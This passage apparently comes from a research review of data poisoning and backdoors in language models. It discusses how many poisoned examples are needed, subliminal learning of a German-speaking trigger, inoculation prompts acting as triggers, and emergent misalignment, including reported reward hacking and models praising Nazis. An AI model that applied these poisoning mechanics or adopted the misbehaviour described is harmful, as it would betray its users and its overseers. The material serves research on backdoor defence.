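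Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, provide a more careful yardstick. They analyze Guess and Check. Let $\tilde p$ be the prior probability of drawing a network that computes the true rule. They prove that the error on new inputs is below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of labels $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

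The idea behind the proof is that Guess and Check examines about $1/\tilde p$ networks before it finds the true rule. It returns a wrong network only if one of these fits all the labels by chance, which is unlikely when there are enough labels.

If the prior gave the key rule a probability of $2^{-160}$, about 2,400 labels would be enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. Kaneko's models had at least four times that many labels in the largest runs and showed no sign of having learned anything general. So either fine-tuning does not behave like a draw from the posterior here, or networks that compute the key rule are far rarer than one in $2^{160}$.

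### A search without partial credit

Cryptographers use rules of this type because they are hard to learn. Kaneko notes that recovering the key from labeled lists is a problem called Learning With Rounding, which has no efficient solution if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. But that assumption concerns much longer keys. Kaneko chose 16 numbers as a convenient length for the text and does not claim that such a key is secure, so the theory only roughly explains the failure.

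Gradient descent has difficulty here because getting only some of the weights right doesn't reduce the error. A network with 15 of the 16 weights exactly right and one wrong still does no better than guessing. A gradient is an average over examples of how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Two random keys produce almost unrelated labels, and a given network can be noticeably correlated with only a tiny fraction of so many unrelated labelings. For a typical key, the gradient is therefore almost the same as for any other key.

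Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, turned this into a number. For rules that multiply $n$ uniformly random inputs by a random key and take the remainder after division by $q$, the variance of the gradient across keys is roughly

$$q^{\,1 - n/2}$$

up to factors that depend on the network and the loss. With $q$ = 1,024 and $n$ = 16, this is about $10^{-21}$, so the part of the gradient that depends on the key is typically of the order of $3 \times 10^{-11}$. Averaging over 10,000 examples leaves random noise of the order of 1%, hundreds of millions of times larger. (Takhanov assumes that $q$ is prime, which 1,024 is not, so these are only orders of magnitude.) By this estimate, learning the key from average gradients would take something like $10^{21}$ examples. An older theorem that Takhanov and colleagues cite gives a similar answer. It covers methods that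 use the data only through approximate averages and puts their running time at about $q^{(n-1)/2}$, here more than $10^{22}$ steps. Neither result strictly covers a network that passes over the same finite dataset several times, because such a network can also exploit the peculiarities of individual examples. In practice it seems to use them for memorizing.

These bounds describe an average over keys, so they allow exceptions such as the sum rule. A model that already represents the sum of a list can get partial credit by adjusting its nine or so switching points one at a time.

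The same gap between the posterior and what a search finds also appears without cryptography. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) calculates the posterior for a network with one hidden layer that learns from the outputs of another such network. With enough data, most of the posterior probability belongs to solutions that recover the other network's hidden weights. In simulations, these solutions could still be hard to reach. In one case, a method designed to sample from the posterior found them only when it started with information about the answer. Without that information, such a method may not reach them if it has to move through parameter space in small steps.

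If this is what happened to Kaneko's models, gradient descent missed a backdoor that the posterior overwhelmingly favors, and the Bayesian-sampling view fails for the key rule. The usual worry is the opposite, that gradient descent might reach backdoors that the posterior disfavors.

### A prior that favors memorizing

A defender of the Bayesian-sampling view can reply that the posterior never favored the key rule. Networks that compute that rule might be so rare that networks that memorize the labels are more probable.

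A network without the key rule cannot predict the labels, so fitting each one cuts the remaining prior volume about in half. Memorizing 10,000 labels therefore takes about 10,000 bits, or 6,900 nats. A posterior sampler would be more likely to memorize only if networks with the key rule were even rarer in the prior, requiring more than 6,900 nats. That is over 60 times the 111 nats needed to specify the key.

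This is more plausible than it sounds, because the network also has to do the arithmetic. Buzaglo and colleagues show that if a small network can compute a rule, the negative log of the rule's prior probability is at most roughly the number of weights in that network times the log of the number of values each weight can take. With 256 possible values per weight, 6,900 nats corresponds to about 1,250 weights. A circuit that multiplies 16 numbers by constants, adds the products and finds the remainder could easily need more weights than that if it had to be built from scratch.

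Another of Kaneko's experiments suggests that the posterior did favor the key rule, but the search failed to find it. Kaneko put the key at the start of every input, in both training and testing, and the models then gave the backdoor response to 74–85% of new triggered lists, about the same as for the sum rule. The models could evidently do the arithmetic once they could read the key. The original models lacked only the 160-bit key, which a network with billions of parameters ought to be able to store using much less than 6,900 nats.

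The strength of the argument depends on a surprising result. The models would have had to multiply 16 pairs of numbers up to 1,023 and combine the products before writing the first word of their response. By the same reasoning as for the sum rule, they would have learned to do this from about 100 triggered lists. Yet Takhanov and colleagues note that networks have trouble learning even a single multiplication with remainders for a prime as small as 97. Kaneko has not released the code or the trained models, so it would be good to see someone reproduce the result before relying on it.

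Two further experiments could separate the explanations without it. The first is to use more data. Each added label increases the number of nats needed to memorize the data, but not the number needed to specify the rule. If the prior is the obstacle and the rule takes, say, 50,000 nats, a posterior sampler should switch to the rule at around 70,000 labels. If the obstacle is an uninformative gradient, even a million labels should make no difference.

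The other is to change the order of the examples. Takhanov finds that the gradient reveals more about the key when the inputs are small. For lists of zeros and ones, the bound is too weak to rule out learning. A researcher could train one model on such lists first and on the full range of numbers afterward, and train another on the same examples in random order. The posterior is the same for both. If only the first model learned the key rule, the second model's failure would be due to the search.

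The search explanation currently looks stronger because it predicts failure from the structure of the rule alone. The explanation from the prior depends on a penalty that nobody has measured, and the experiment with the visible key is evidence against such a penalty. The prior may well contribute, though.

### Triggers made of several strings

Most conditions that a network might pick up by accident are more complex than one rare string but easier to learn than a rule based on a cryptographic key. Kaneko's second experiment tested some conditions in this range. The trigger was a conjunction, meaning that an input counted as triggered only if it contained all $k$ chosen tokens, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko drew the data from 300,000 chat examples and trained on sets of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples, with five random seeds each, to find the smallest set with which a model's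 error on new inputs was 5% or less.

The required number of examples grew with the length of the conjunction, roughly in proportion to $k$ by Kaneko's account. The backdoored models needed about 0.85 times as many examples as the models trained to recognize the trigger, as one would expect from the lemma. The measurement of growth is coarse because neighboring training sets differ in size by a factor of about three. A tenfold increase is only about two steps, so it would be hard to tell proportional growth from slightly slower or faster growth.

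The posterior-odds formula also predicts proportional growth if each example contributes the same likelihood gain, because the prior probability of a conjunction should shrink by a similar factor with every added token. This is some of the better evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how much information the trigger rule contains. Souly and colleagues could not test this dependence with their 250-document experiments.

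However, a rule's description length can't be the only thing that determines whether poisoning can teach it. Picking ten tokens from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes a little over 100 nats if their order doesn't matter, and the secret key takes 111. Despite these nearly equal lengths, the models learned the ten-token rule from at most 10,000 examples and made no progress on the secret-key rule. The obvious difference is again that the ten-token rule gives partial credit. Each of the ten tokens is more common in triggered inputs than in others, so a network that learns to detect one of them already makes fewer errors, and it can learn the rest one by one.

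The poisoned examples show which tokens might matter, but not that the trigger requires all ten. A network that reacts to just one of the tokens gets every triggered example right. It errs only on clean inputs that contain that token but lack some of the others, so these near misses are needed to teach the exact conjunction. If the clean data contain few of them, the network may learn a broader rule than the poisoner intended, and its attack success rate will still look perfect.

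Kaneko also tested three trigger rules, taken from earlier research, that don't depend on a fixed string. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoor response appeared on 84% of new triggered inputs when the trigger was a grammatical template, 78% when it was a writing style, and 71% when it was a statistical pattern in word choice. Fuzzier conditions seem harder to learn, although these rates may also reflect inputs where it's hard to judge whether the condition holds.

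### More complex behaviors

The formula has a less intuitive implication for the behavior that the trigger switches on. Suppose that the behavior is a fixed piece of text that costs $X$ nats to specify, and that the trigger costs $T$. The prior cost of the backdoor is then about $T + X$. But a model without the backdoor would also assign the text a log-probability of about $-X$ every time it occurs, so each poisoned example gains about $X$ nats. The number of examples needed is

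$$\frac{T + X}{X} = 1 + \frac{T}{X}$$

which falls as the behavior gets more elaborate. An ideal Bayesian learner should therefore need fewer examples for a long and unusual fixed behavior than for a short and ordinary one, because each example of it is so much harder to explain as a coincidence.

In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), models learned a one-word reply to a trigger from about 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples. The trends were similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Below 50 to 100 poisoned examples, the models sometimes also gave the reply without the trigger, so they seem to have learned the reply before they learned to limit it to prompts containing the trigger.

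Pallakonda and colleagues found that the threshold for an agent behavior lay between 750 and 1,000 fine-tuning examples. Clean examples helped determine whether the behavior stayed limited to triggered inputs. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behavior on at most 2% of untriggered inputs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 7 of 27 did.

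Hu and colleagues pretrained a model on data that included 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the total. On 1.4% of triggered prompts, the model showed the planted agent behavior in at least one of 32 attempts. With a poisoning rate 20 times higher, the figure was 0.8%, a reversal they attribute to noise in single runs.

These studies used different models, training settings and definitions of success, and the learning rate alone can shift the threshold severalfold. So nobody yet knows how much of the gap between 50 and 750 examples is due to the behavior. A clean comparison would vary only the length of a fixed response, using the same trigger, model and training settings. If longer responses needed more examples, the likely reason would be the number of parameter updates needed to build the behavior, since each example would provide more evidence.

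## Poisoned examples that work only when clean examples are added

In the experiments described so far, clean data either hardly affected a backdoor or confined it to its trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little or no visible effect by themselves. When they added clean examples of the same task, the models learned a backdoor. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. The poisoned examples probably fit several rules, including the backdoor, and training probably tends to produce a broader rule unless clean data contradict it.

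### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls by training it on number sequences from another model that preferred owls.

Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They discarded any response that was not a plain list of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained the trigger "Michael" but no German. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and gave them everyday prompts, such as a request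 for a short story.

After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that contained "Michael" and to none of the control prompts, which contained a different name or no name.

Adding data also lengthens training, so the team trained other copies on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. These copies still produced no German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones led to German in at most 4% of responses. When the team removed the trigger names from all the lists, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

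The team also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, rose to an average of 59% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned. When the team repeated the experiment with newly generated lists, the rate was only 37% at the same share, so the rise and fall is a more reliable result than the height of the peak.

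### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

The same pattern appeared in three experiments in which no model passed on a hidden trait, so the effect is not specific to subliminal learning.

| Experiment | Trigger | Behavior | Rate with poisoned examples alone | Rate with contrastive clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird names | The name "Michael" | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
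| Reward hacking | A system prompt | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | A white corner patch | Reading 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the first experiment's poisoned examples, requests for a bird species were answered with obsolete names from a 19th-century book by the naturalist John James Audubon. The clean examples used names from the same book that are still current. The team then asked questions unrelated to birds. With 600 poisoned examples, adding 20,000 clean ones made Qwen3-8B adopt a 19th-century persona in most of its answers to Michael, a ninefold increase, but rarely in answers to people with other names. The language model that scored the answers was lenient. When a human rater checked 220 answers it had marked as positive from a second model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, only 55% showed a coherent persona. The true rates are therefore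 probably lower, but leniency is unlikely to explain the ninefold increase.

Longer training does not explain it either. Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma on 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, keeping the total number of examples and training steps the same. The persona appeared in 7.7% of the answers to Michael, compared with 77.3% when there were 600 poisoned examples.

The reward-hacking examples show an assistant exploiting the way its work is graded, for instance by stuffing a definition with keywords. Their system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, stated that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Every training set had 970 examples, so here clean examples replaced poisoned ones and the number of training steps stayed the same. Models trained only on poisoned examples gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time under this system prompt, not much more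 than the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under this prompt but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt. This is the weakest of the results, and it is slightly inflated because the team picked the point in training with the highest rate.

For the digits, the team used a small network that could already classify them. They fine-tuned it on 500 patched images of the digits 0 to 4, all labeled 7, along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never had the patch during fine-tuning. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 made the network about six times as likely to classify these patched test images as 7. All runs had 1,500 training steps, so the network was trained on each poisoned image less often when there were more clean ones.

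Unrelated clean data did not have the same effect. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German to zero, and the same replacement in the bird experiment almost eliminated the persona. Adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of the clean digits 0 to 4 lowered the network's error rate on patched digits to 6.2%. Ordinary data had some effect only in the reward-hacking experiment. With four common datasets in place of the matched clean examples, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 6.0% for math problems to 9.7% for general instructions.

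### Two rules that fit the same poisoned examples

The digit experiment shows most clearly what the network learns without clean data. Its training images of the digits 0 to 4 all have a patch and the label 7. They fit two rules, either that the patch means 7 or that these digits count as 7s. Without clean examples, the network also classified 83.5% of unpatched digits 0 to 4 as 7, so it had largely learned the rule about the digits, which has no effect on a patched 8.

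In the same way, a model trained only on Michael's number lists can learn to associate German with continuing lists of numbers. An everyday question contains no number list, so the model doesn't answer it in German.

Clarke and colleagues describe this ambiguity with a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients. As in the linear classifiers, the penalty amounts to a bell-curve prior, so the regression gives the exact Bayesian answer to a simplified version of the problem. It has one feature for the task and another for the trigger. Let θ be the strength of the behavior in the poisoned examples, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of it that the regression attributes to the task and to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, it minimizes

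$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The factor $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ are the penalties for attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger, both measured in examples. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task shapes the whole prompt and response while the trigger is a single name, and a larger feature needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same change in behavior.

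At the minimum, the share of the behavior attributed to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The table shows $L$ for 5,000 poisoned examples, with the values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ that the team chose for illustration.

| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Loosely similar task (q = 0.1) | Unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
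| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Without clean data, the penalty for attributing the behavior to the task is 30 times smaller than for attributing it to the trigger, so only about 3% of the behavior is attributed to the trigger. Each clean example of the same task increases the task's penalty, because the behavior is absent. The two penalties are equal after 1,450 such examples, and beyond that the trigger has the smaller penalty. Unrelated clean examples don't change the task's penalty.

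The penalty $c$ grows with the inverse square of the trigger's strength, as the prior's penalty on a faint trigger did in the linear classifier. A more prominent trigger should therefore need less contrast. But nobody has measured $a$ or $c$ for a language model, so the regression explains the shape of the results but doesn't show how strong the prior is.

Measurements inside the models support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how the German instruction changes Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and how far fine-tuning had shifted them in the same direction. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was about 14% as large as the instruction's effect for prompts with "Michael" and 7% for other names. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, it was about 82% for "Michael" and 4% for other names. The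 poisoned lists had therefore shifted the first model slightly toward German for all names, but too little to show in its answers.

### Clean data as evidence against a broader rule

Clean data canceled out of the posterior-odds formula when the alternative to a backdoor was a network without the behavior. They do not cancel when the alternative is a network that shows the behavior throughout the task, with or without the trigger. Call such networks $U$, for unconditional. Suppose they fit the poisoned examples as well as the backdoored networks $B$ do, but lose $h$ nats on each of $m$ contrastive clean examples. Then

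$$\log\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = m\,h - \log\frac{P(U)}{P(B)}$$

Now the poisoned examples cancel out, so all the evidence for the condition comes from the clean ones. In the film-review example, a network that calls every review positive fits the 100 poisoned reviews perfectly. But if half of the 9,900 clean reviews are negative, and each negative review counts 4.6 nats against this network, the total against it is about 23,000 nats. The clean data seemed irrelevant in that example only because they had already ruled out this network.

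These results count against the view that the prior, here the pull toward the pretrained model, barely resists narrow behaviors. When the data fit both a narrow rule and a broader one, the models did not learn the narrow rule, and for Qwen3-8B a twentyfold increase in poisoned lists hardly changed that. But the resistance is only relative to the broader rule, and a few thousand clean examples could overcome it.

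Ordinary pretraining text may supply such contrast by default, though Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. A model that always wrote gibberish would badly predict billions of tokens of clean text, as well as the ordinary text before the trigger in each of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. The regression is also consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean text hardly matters. With 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples and 0.77 with infinitely many, so beyond 100,000 clean examples, $L$ depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

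### A persona learned from 90 examples

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which clean data had a different effect. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the training data contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, which served as the trigger. The data also included 3,000 benign examples, which were general instructions and math problems with the model's own answers.

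After this training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but it took on the persona when a prompt asked for the special format. Clarke and colleagues point out that training on the 90 examples alone also produced the persona, without limiting it to the format. The benign examples narrowed a behavior that the model would have learned anyway, whereas the clean number lists made a previously invisible behavior appear.

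The two results are compatible because the two broad rules would show up in different places. Answering every question as Hitler affects nearly every conversation, so a test finds it at once and general instructions are enough to contradict it. Connecting German with number lists affects only number lists. The digit classifier showed both patterns in a single network. Clean data confined an existing behavior to the patch on the digits 0 to 4, and created the patch's effect on the unpoisoned digits.

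The pretrained model had already learned the biography, and all the answers pointed to the same person, so the ninety examples only had to train the model to use what it had learned. Their small number is therefore weak evidence about how much information a network needs to learn a persona from scratch.

### Inoculation prompts as triggers

The system prompt in the reward-hacking experiment comes from inoculation prompting, a technique developers use to prevent bad behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) add an instruction to the training data that explicitly requests an unwanted behavior, and remove the instruction when people use the model. The model should then learn to associate the behavior with the instruction and not adopt it generally. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using this technique to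 train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Inoculation deliberately creates what this report calls a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data for the Hitler persona. They asked the models for their name, in the special format. Without inoculation, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. After inoculation, nine of ten models rarely or never gave that answer when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was present, the rate was close to 100%.

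The models had not learned a precise trigger rule. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers for some models and never for others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", had a substantial effect. A different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower rule that only very similar wording could trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a possible reason, though its evidence is only correlational. A prompt revived the suppressed behavior more strongly when it put the model into an internal state close to the one during training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning.

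Clean examples can confine a behavior to its trigger or weaken the trigger's effect, depending on the prompts they are paired with. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) repeated a small set of clean examples until they made up a quarter of training, and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behavior. The behavior then appeared less often under prompts that did not request it. Placing clean answers under the inoculation prompt instead weakened the link between prompt and behavior, roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced. Both results are what one would expect if clean examples act as evidence against the broad rule when the trigger is absent and against the backdoor when it is present.

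Inoculation also shows that a model can sometimes learn a conditional rule without contrasting data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and no clean examples. Every example came with a prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. On other questions, 53% of the model's answers were harmful with the prompt and 11% without it. At a higher learning rate, removing the prompt no longer limited the harmful behavior, so the outcome depended on the learning rate as well as the data.

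A prompt that describes the behavior probably needs less contrast because the pretrained model is already more likely to behave badly when given one. This can't be the full explanation, because irrelevant prompts sometimes work too. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) put the same unrelated sentence before every training example. In some setups, the model then showed the trained traits less when the sentence was missing. In another setup, irrelevant sentences made the traits generalize better. Most of their results come from single runs, so it is hard to say when a fixed prompt becomes a trigger by itself.

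### When the regression model fails

When trained only on poisoned examples, the regression attributes at most $a/(a + c)$ of the behavior to the trigger, however many examples there are. This limit did not hold for Gemma-3-4b-it. When trained only on poisoned number lists, it never answered in German after 15,000 lists. In the best evaluation of each run, it answered in German on an average of 26% of the prompts with "Michael" after 50,000 lists and 100% after 200,000. It answered no control prompt in German, so it had learned the narrow rule without any clean lists. For this model, contrastive data reduced the number of poisoned examples needed but were not necessary.

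The result also depended on how the team made the poisoned lists. When the German-instructed model wrote its lists for prompts without a name and the team inserted "Michael" afterward, 30,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones were enough for Qwen3-8B to answer Michael in German 28% to 70% of the time. The regression treats both kinds of list as identical.

It also has no batches, but batch size affected the results. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned no German in nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, even though smaller batches mean more training steps. With batches of 256, all three runs produced some German, up to 24%. The backdoor began to appear at roughly one poisoned example per batch. Adding clean lists to 500 poisoned ones could therefore weaken the backdoor again, because each batch would contain fewer poisoned lists on average. Like the batch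 effects in the Pythia runs, these differences must come from the optimizer. The threshold of one per batch doesn't apply generally, because the 250 documents in language-model pretraining worked despite being spread much more thinly. Those documents showed the behavior openly, whereas each number list carries only a faint trace of it.

### AdamW and plain SGD

The choice of optimizer had the largest effect. Most of these experiments used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its gradients. Plain SGD applies one learning rate to all parameters. With 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists, Gemma reached German rates of 88% to 98% with AdamW, but it never answered in German with plain SGD at any of three learning rates.

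In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B learned a little of the persona when trained with SGD but did not tie it to the trigger. The persona rate was 8.8% with "Michael" and 10.1% without it. When the same starting model was trained on the same mixture of data with AdamW, it learned a conditional rule. The rate was then between 16% and 80.5% with "Michael" and at most 5% without it. Clarke and colleagues caution that they may have trained the SGD runs too little.

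In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between SGD and Adam without triggers, even though their SGD runs reached a comparably low training loss. They attribute the difference to a small number of parameters with very large gradients. Under SGD, these gradients dominate the updates and obscure the trait's weak but consistent signal, while Adam scales them down. They could not reproduce a concurrent study's finding that SGD can transmit traits after careful tuning.

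The method of fine-tuning is another possible cause. Nearly all these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Clarke and colleagues have evidence against LoRA being the cause here, because Gemma also learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs that trained every weight. But the behavior later vanished completely in six of those runs, compared with none of nine comparable LoRA runs.

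SGD and Adam also differ in much simpler networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares them on two-layer networks that separate clusters of points. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. If this carries over to language models, Adam may make conditional rules easier to learn by letting parameters with small gradients, such as those that respond to a single name, move nearly as far as the rest. In the regression, that would correspond to a smaller gap between $a$ and $c$. Part of the prior's apparent bias toward the broader rule would then come from the optimizer, and a backdoor that is easy to learn with AdamW could be much harder to learn with SGD from the same examples.

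## Training for narrow misbehavior that produces general misbehavior

The models trained on poisoned number lists learned a broader rule than "answer Michael in German" because nothing in the data ruled it out. Emergent misalignment is a larger case of this, in which a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad output begins to misbehave in conversations about different subjects. Fine-tuning rewards only the narrow behavior, so the prior evidently helps determine how broadly the model misbehaves.

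### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Dubiński and colleagues report that it rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

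Training on secure code did not have this effect. On the original tests, training on the same insecure code didn't either when users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the change.

In another variant, the training answers contained insecure code when a trigger appeared in the request and secure code otherwise. The resulting backdoor made the model misbehave broadly when the trigger was present, but hardly ever without it. The secure examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, but no example showed that the misbehavior should be limited to code.

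Training small models on insecure code has only a weak effect on their general behavior. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions after training on insecure code and 1.3% after secure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got clearer results with three text datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and could produce it with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible.

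### Forcing a narrow solution

A model that gives bad advice only about medicine would seem to fit the medical dataset as well as one that gives bad advice about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training finds the second kind, first in a July 2025 post and then in a 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. To obtain the first kind, they added a penalty to the training loss:

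$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bad advice}}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\text{other}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $D_{\text{other}}$ is the KL divergence between the outputs of the fine-tuned model θ and the original model $\theta_0$ on other subjects, and β is the penalty's weight. Models trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, so gradient descent can reach a narrow solution.

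The general solution was better by each of the team's measures. It had a lower training loss for a parameter change of the same norm, or length, so it needed a smaller change to fit the data equally well. Its loss also rose less when the team added random noise. Kaczér and colleagues note that the narrow solution is fragile, because misalignment becomes general again after a little training without the penalty.

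One weakness of this comparison is that the narrow solution was found under an extra constraint. An unconstrained search should almost by definition reach a lower loss for a given norm, and there may be a more efficient narrow solution that training with the penalty did not find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate. No run had both clearly less general misalignment and a similar or lower training loss. This makes it less likely that an easily reached narrow solution exists, though only for one model and one dataset.

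The lower loss also suggests that the two solutions may not fit the data equally well. Suppose the general solution predicts the training answers better by 0.001 nats per token. Over 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each, that is 600 nats of evidence in its favor. Some of the prior's apparent preference for the general solution may therefore be a small but consistent advantage in likelihood.

### What norm and robustness say about prior volume

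Norm and robustness are both parts of an approximate formula for prior volume. Suppose the fine-tuning prior is a bell curve of spread σ around the pretrained parameters. A solution lies at a distance $\delta_i$ from them in direction $i$, and its behavior stays about the same within a distance $r_i$ of the solution. If $r_i$ is much smaller than σ in every direction, the negative log of its prior volume is, apart from a constant,

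$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2} + \sum_i \ln\frac{\sigma}{r_i}$$

The first sum is the squared norm of the parameter change, divided by $2\sigma^2$. The second sum is smaller for solutions that tolerate larger disturbances. Shorter, more robust updates therefore have a larger prior volume.

A difference in robustness too small to notice in a noise test could outweigh a 20% difference in norm. In an invented example, the first sum is 100 nats for the general solution. If the narrow solution's norm is 20% larger, its first sum is 144 nats, which makes its prior volume smaller by a factor of about $10^{19}$. If the narrow solution also tolerates 1% less movement in each of a million directions, the second sum adds another 10,000 nats to the difference.

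A noise test also averages curvature in the wrong way for estimating volume. Like the summed curvature around backdoored networks, its result mostly reflects the steepest directions, which matter little for volume. For example, suppose one solution has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, and another has a curvature of 20 in both. Noise raises the loss of the first solution about 2.5 times as much, even though the region around the first solution is twice as large.

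Another problem with the norm is that it depends on how the network is parameterized. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the norm but not the function. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the local learning coefficient avoids this problem. Given enough data, the Bayesian posterior favors whichever of two equal-loss solutions has the smaller coefficient. With 6,000 independent examples, a difference of 10 in the coefficient shifts the log posterior odds by about 10 ln 6,000, or 87 nats. Measuring the coefficient for the narrow and general solutions would be a better test than those based on norm and noise. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the geometry that the coefficient measures also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

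If training favors the general solution because it has a small norm, a stronger penalty on large weights should make misbehavior spread further. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic with the rate on other topics. When they converted both rates to positions on a bell curve, the results fell close to a straight line, whose slope measures how readily the behavior spreads. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the weight penalty altered the slope for any topic by at most 0.13, while training only the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28. The spread therefore depended more on which parameters could change than on the weight penalty. This is only moderate evidence against the norm explanation, because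 when all weights are trainable, such a penalty normally pulls them toward zero rather than toward their pretrained values.

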